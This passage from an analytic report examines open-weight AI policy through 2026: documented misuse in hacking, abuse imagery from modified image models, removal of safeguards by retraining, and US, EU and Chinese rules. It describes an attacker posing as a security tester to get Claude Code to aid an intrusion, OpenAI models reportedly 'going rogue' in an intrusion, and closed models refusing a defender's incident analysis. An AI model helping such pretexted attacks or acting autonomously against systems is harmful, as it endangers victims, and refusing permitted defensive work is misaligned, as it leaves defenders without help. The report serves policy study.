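Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards, while the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to get around. Some groups got around them anyway, including one that posed as an engineer running security tests and got Claude Code to help it move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Another, a small business that sells hacking tools, consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

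In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a campaign that allows a closer comparison, because the attacker tried both open and closed models. The attacker, based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, mainly used DeepSeek to choose targets and attempt break-ins without supervision, but these automated attempts compromised nothing. The attacker used conventional manual methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it believed was linked to the campaign, and that it had disabled the account before hearing from Unit 42.

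The attacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so keeping the weights private would have made no difference. DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. The closed developer stopped the attacker and the open one did not, but this shows that developers differ in how strictly they supervise their services and is not good evidence against open weights.

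The attack with the clearest harm is also the hardest to trace to a particular model. Over four days in July 2026, hackers used a system of AI agents to map 21 Taiwanese government systems, break into 85 accounts and take about 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli firm Dream (Liu, *Is this the future of cyberwarfare?*). Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers had combined AI agents with conventional methods. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the operation to open-source AI models. But the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are frameworks that let a model use tools and carry out a series of actions, and they can run on open or closed models. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) notes that Dream could not determine which model the hackers had used.

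None of these cases meets all three parts of the test. The Taiwan attack did harm, but nobody has publicly established that an open-weight model was involved. TeamT5's evidence comes closest, since it connects DeepSeek with state hacking. The firm's researchers also said hackers value being able to customise the model, which is easier with the weights. But the evidence does not show how many hackers ran their own copies or what they would have achieved without DeepSeek.

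Open weights have helped defenders too. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an intrusion by OpenAI's closed models. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) describes the intrusion as an autonomous cyberattack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case is a concrete example in support of Delangue's argument, but the company has far more AI expertise than a hospital.

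### Sexual images of adults and children

Image models need separate treatment because the harm is common and the role of the weights is easier to see. Kapoor and colleagues had already judged in early 2024 that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images being made of real adults without their consent.

The evidence on child abuse material is stronger. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They rely partly on a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Their statement does not include an estimate of how many images people have made with these tools. Two of the Carnegie signers, Henderson and Seger,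 co-wrote the paper.

This meets the first two parts of the test, and the ranking suggests that offenders find closed services less useful, which bears on the third. But this does not clearly overturn point 5, because the signers excluded small models, including those that people build to do harm. That exclusion is hard to maintain for images, because the harmful models are modified versions of other models, often general image models that a company published for ordinary uses. If a major company released the original, that release falls under point 5 even though the modified version does not.

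Stable Diffusion is the obvious example of such a general model. The signers could reasonably disagree about whether Stability AI was a major company and whether the benefits to artists and researchers outweigh the abuse. They were right, though, to call the problem neglected. Casper and colleagues describe filtering abuse images out of training data as a widely recognised way to make models safer, but report that developers have no standard practice for blocking sources with a lot of adult content.

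### Safeguards that survive release

In question 11 the signers asked what could protect people once a model's weights are public. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals and switch off a separate filter that screens requests and answers. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Some are modified copies of gpt-oss, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counted hundreds of those copies. This matches the prediction in point 3, though the number of modified models does not measure how many people use them for harm.

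Removing dangerous material before training is more promising. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If a model knows how to do something dangerous but refuses to help, an attacker can overcome the refusal with a little retraining, whereas teaching a model a subject it never learned takes suitable data, skill and computing power.

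Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others that tested this idea in biology. The researchers passed the training text through several stages of filtering to take out material related to biological threats, and then trained models on what was left. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for the training. The resulting models knew significantly less about dangerous biology, and filtering of this kind also made models harder to retrain for harmful uses. The cost was that the filters discarded many harmless documents as well. (O'Brien and Casper's paper is not an outside review, since O'Brien is one of its authors.)

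OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, by contrast, had little visible effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the method matter, but a precise comparison isn't possible because developers publish too little about how much they filtered. They also find that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxicity. Filtering may be least suited to hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Hacking is also the area with the most evidence of language model misuse.

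Casper and colleagues write that retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive. That would still help against an amateur, but much less against the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss.

### What the missing evidence can show

Question 7 was about how well developers monitor their models after release. They mostly cannot monitor open-weight models, which are widely copied. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b alone. Investigators therefore depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai campaign because the attacker's AI agent had accidentally put its working files on the open internet. Dream found the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files.

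Misuse of closed models can be discovered by chance too. The attack in which hackers consulted ChatGPT became public because researchers came across thousands of the hackers' screenshots on a shared drive. Developers of closed models sometimes report the misuse they find, but Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not. Counting known incidents would therefore be a poor way to judge whether open or closed models do more harm.

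People who favour open release can point out that more than two years after the report, nobody has traced a large-scale catastrophe to open weights. This is evidence about the most extreme dangers, because a biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, even if no one could tell which model the attackers had used. In October 2026, Casper and others still described the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

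The lack of reported cases means much less for fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, because open models could contribute to thousands of such cases without a victim or the police ever learning that a model was involved. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", and that governments which wait for clear evidence may act too late. Most of those two years also passed before any open model came near Kimi K3's result on the simulated network, so the period is a weak guide to what people will do with models of that strength.

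Investigators could make later judgements easier by reporting which model an attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines or on a developer's service. Unit 42 reported both details. Without the second, its DeepSeek case would have looked like a harm caused by open weights.

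## Have governments moved past "open versus closed"?

Governments have largely stopped arguing about whether developers should be free to publish model weights. The United States, the European Union and China all allow it. The Carnegie signers expected the next debate to be about where to draw lines in specific cases, but governments have made less progress on that. Much of the argument in Washington since July 2026 has instead been about whether a model is Chinese and whether its developer copied an American one.

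### Early tests in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels

NTIA published its report on open weights on 30 July 2024, a week after the Carnegie paper, and reached a similar view. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

The fight over California's SB 1047 was more heated. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, test for catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Supporters of open models feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with modified copies, although amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Lessig supported the bill and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided after the amendments that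 its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, so the veto did not settle the dispute over open weights.

The EU's AI Act came closer to the kind of line the signers had in mind. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the technical documentation the Act requires of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Above that threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties to test for serious risks and reduce them.

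On 23 July 2025, exactly a year after the Carnegie paper, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan encouraged open models, partly in the hope that American ones would become global standards, and let developers decide whether to release their models openly. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, but did not make release depend on the results. The plan adopted the first half of point 1, that open models have a legitimate role, but had no equivalent of the second half, that a "select subset" needs more caution.

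### Cuéllar's report and California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, including the Carnegie signer Tino Cuéllar, to lead a working group on advanced AI. The group's June 2025 final report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, accept outside assessment, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their risk thresholds and safeguards, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

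"Beyond Open vs. Closed" called for public explanations of release decisions, better incident monitoring and "new channels for protected whistleblowing", and the law has some counterpart to each. Cuéllar is a plausible link between the report and the law. But these ideas were common by 2025, and SB 1047 had already included protection for whistleblowers, so the law might well have been the same if the Bellagio group had never met.

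SB 53 also contains a version of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Earlier AI releases therefore cannot raise the baseline, a limit the Carnegie paper did not set. SB 1047 had a similar clause. SB 53 applies to both open and closed models, and its security rules cover only unreleased weights, so developers remain free to publish their weights.

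### Several definitions of open source

Point 7, that open models are not the same as open-source software, has influenced vocabulary more than practice. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to share the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Many programmers complained that this lets developers keep the data private. Meta, which called its Llama models open source, rejected the definition because Llama's licence was too restrictive to qualify.

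The AI Act has its own, looser test, based on the licence and on whether the weights and basic technical information are public. A model can therefore be open source under European law but not under the Initiative's definition. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for the top level of a Linux Foundation scale, which requires more than either definition. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* offers developers and regulators a common vocabulary for choosing a level of openness case by case, without naming one as correct. That is close to what the signers advised in point 2.

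### Kimi K3 and the threat of curbs

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for coding websites, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from a Washington think tank. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models and had tried before. In 2025 they had considered:

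- putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- issuing a security warning to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain powers against Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four, but some of those colleagues had since left the government. A listing may deter cautious companies, but it does not remove weights that are already public. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Nvidia distributes a compressed version of its GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July intrusion. This casts doubt on Axios's report that a listing would effectively cut off American access.

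Officials then turned to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration distinguished ordinary distillation, which Kratsios called vital to open innovation, from covert copying on an industrial scale. The evidence for the accusation was disputed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reported that several people he consulted thought Fable 5 had been available for too short a time. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were copied from his company's.

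### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Masnick reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics who had accused the company of wanting a ban.

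Both sides reject a ban and accept that nobody can recall published weights. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the signatories that they widen access and give customers more control. Both sides also want narrow legal measures against illegitimate distillation. But Amodei treats it as a national security issue, while the signatories mostly worry that new rules will restrict legitimate uses.

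Amodei adds that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the main dangers, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and the Chinese military could use a secret model. Officials were considering curbs only on Chinese models, but the letter never mentions China, and its signatories were arguing against a broader ban.

The signatories disagree with Amodei about testing. He wants governments to require tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model might act against its developers' intentions) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories praise testing by outside researchers, which open weights make easier, but do not call for any mandatory tests. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product the maker can withdraw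 but poor for open weights, because by the time someone has demonstrated the harm, the developer can do little about it, as the signatories admit.

Amodei's proposal is also incomplete, because he does not say what test result should stop a release, or whether the same result should have the same consequence for open and closed models. If a dangerous model could pass only when its developer monitored users, no dangerous open model could pass, and the testing rule would amount to a ban on open models above a certain level of capability.

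They also disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories write mainly about computer security, where defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many teams can look for flaws. Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Both could be right about their own field, which is a reason to judge the fields separately.

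Some evidence supports the signatories' view of computer security. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable when it investigated the July intrusion. Both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, so the company turned to GLM-5.2. This shows that defenders need a model that will help them. They could use an open model, or closed developers could give vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, which would be a form of structured access.

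Critics of both sides said financial interests were involved. Masnick argues that Anthropic's position would take away what makes open models useful, and that distillation is learning from a rival's answers, not theft. He notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and had built a library of pirated books. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting in *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is compatible with Amodei's denial, since the chip controls and distillation measures he supports fall well short of a ban on open weights.

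The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. CNAS has a more substantive objection to relaxed release rules, which is that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and a dangerous open model that gets through will spread worldwide. Amodei's plan has the same problem because it depends on tests being good enough.

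Of the organisations represented at Bellagio, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and later Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. The two sides disagreed about whether governments should require testing before release, a question point 4 had left open. The letter also makes the comparison that point 7 warned against. It begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s and suggests that openness will make AI safer, as it did software.

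### The retreat and the August framework

The administration backed away from curbs after the outcry. According to The Decoder, officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but then turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) confirms in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

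Pressure from Silicon Valley may not be the only reason. In June, before Kimi K3 appeared, an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. That summer, industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit, which was scheduled for September.

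Meanwhile, the White House was preparing a system for testing advanced models before release. President Trump had ordered it in early June, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) says that participation is voluntary and that the order bars using the framework to create mandatory licensing. Officials showed companies the details on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, which the government may review for 30 days before release. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models are exempt.

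These accounts come from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings, and outsiders cannot check them against the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the White House still had not published it. The exemption may also have been temporary. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering adding open models, and on 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed reports that they were preparing to do so. The administration does not appear to have announced the change since.

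As reported, the framework reverses the signers' reasoning. They thought open release deserved special attention because it is irreversible, but the government reviews models that developers can still withdraw and exempts those they cannot. One practical defence of the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. But this does not explain exempting American companies that publish weights, which could take part as easily as OpenAI does. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests another motive, that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

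### China's draft export controls

China's government was also debating openness. In early July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and CNAS reports that the options included barring public release. Days later Xi told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and security. He thought officials had little fear of dissidents using open models, given China's surveillance of the internet, but that a growing danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds.

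On 16 October China's government published a draft revision of its list of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with permission (restricted). According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The prohibited items include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

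AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so people abroad could keep using the published weights of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. The ministry promised simplified licences for exports of open-source technology. This implies that a developer might need permission before first publishing a model containing restricted technology, but this is unclear from the summary of the draft. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

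The public consultation closed on 15 November. Beijing does not appear to have published a final list by early December, though companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft came out. The rules' effect on open models will depend on how officials define the restricted technologies and how freely they grant the simplified licences.

### Nationality and distillation as new dividing lines

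Members of Congress have mostly distinguished between models by country of origin. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models to replace them (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

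The committees have concerns that the seven points do not cover. They worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, who could later raise prices or restrict access, and that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A model's origin is relevant to these risks, but rules based on origin are hard to enforce with open weights, because anyone can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product. The committees therefore also want companies to list the AI components in their products.

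A model's nationality is a much worse guide to its risk of misuse. The committees warn that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars, and that it rivals Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. They want American developers to offer a competitive alternative, but an American open model of the same strength would be just as useful to a criminal. The committees would still need the kind of line that the Carnegie signers asked for.

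Whether a developer used distillation is an even poorer guide to how dangerous its model is. Complaints about distillation concern how the developer obtained the model's abilities, and they apply equally to open and closed models. But they matter for openness indirectly, because most of the best open models are Chinese. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how a Commerce Department rule from November and American companies' measures against distillation are together squeezing Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The United States could slow the spread of powerful open models this way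 without restricting open weights.

Openness still determines which rules apply to a developer, but governments treat it in different ways:

| Rule or proposal | Applies to | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Partly exempt, except models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Same duties as closed models |
| US testing framework, as reported by Axios | Leading closed models with national security risks | Left out |
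| House committees' recommendations | Chinese models | Keep Chinese ones out of sensitive uses, build American ones |
| China's draft export list | Listed technologies going abroad | Possible licence before first publication, none for weights already public |

The signers asked in question 16 how countries could overcome their rivalry, and there are some signs of cooperation. AsiaOne reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open weights are a good subject for agreement, because researchers in either country can inspect a published model without trusting the other side. However, they can inspect it only after publication, when a dangerous model is already available. Amodei's plan to test models before release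 would avoid this problem, but he accepts that it would need China's participation to work. He thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, which also threaten China.
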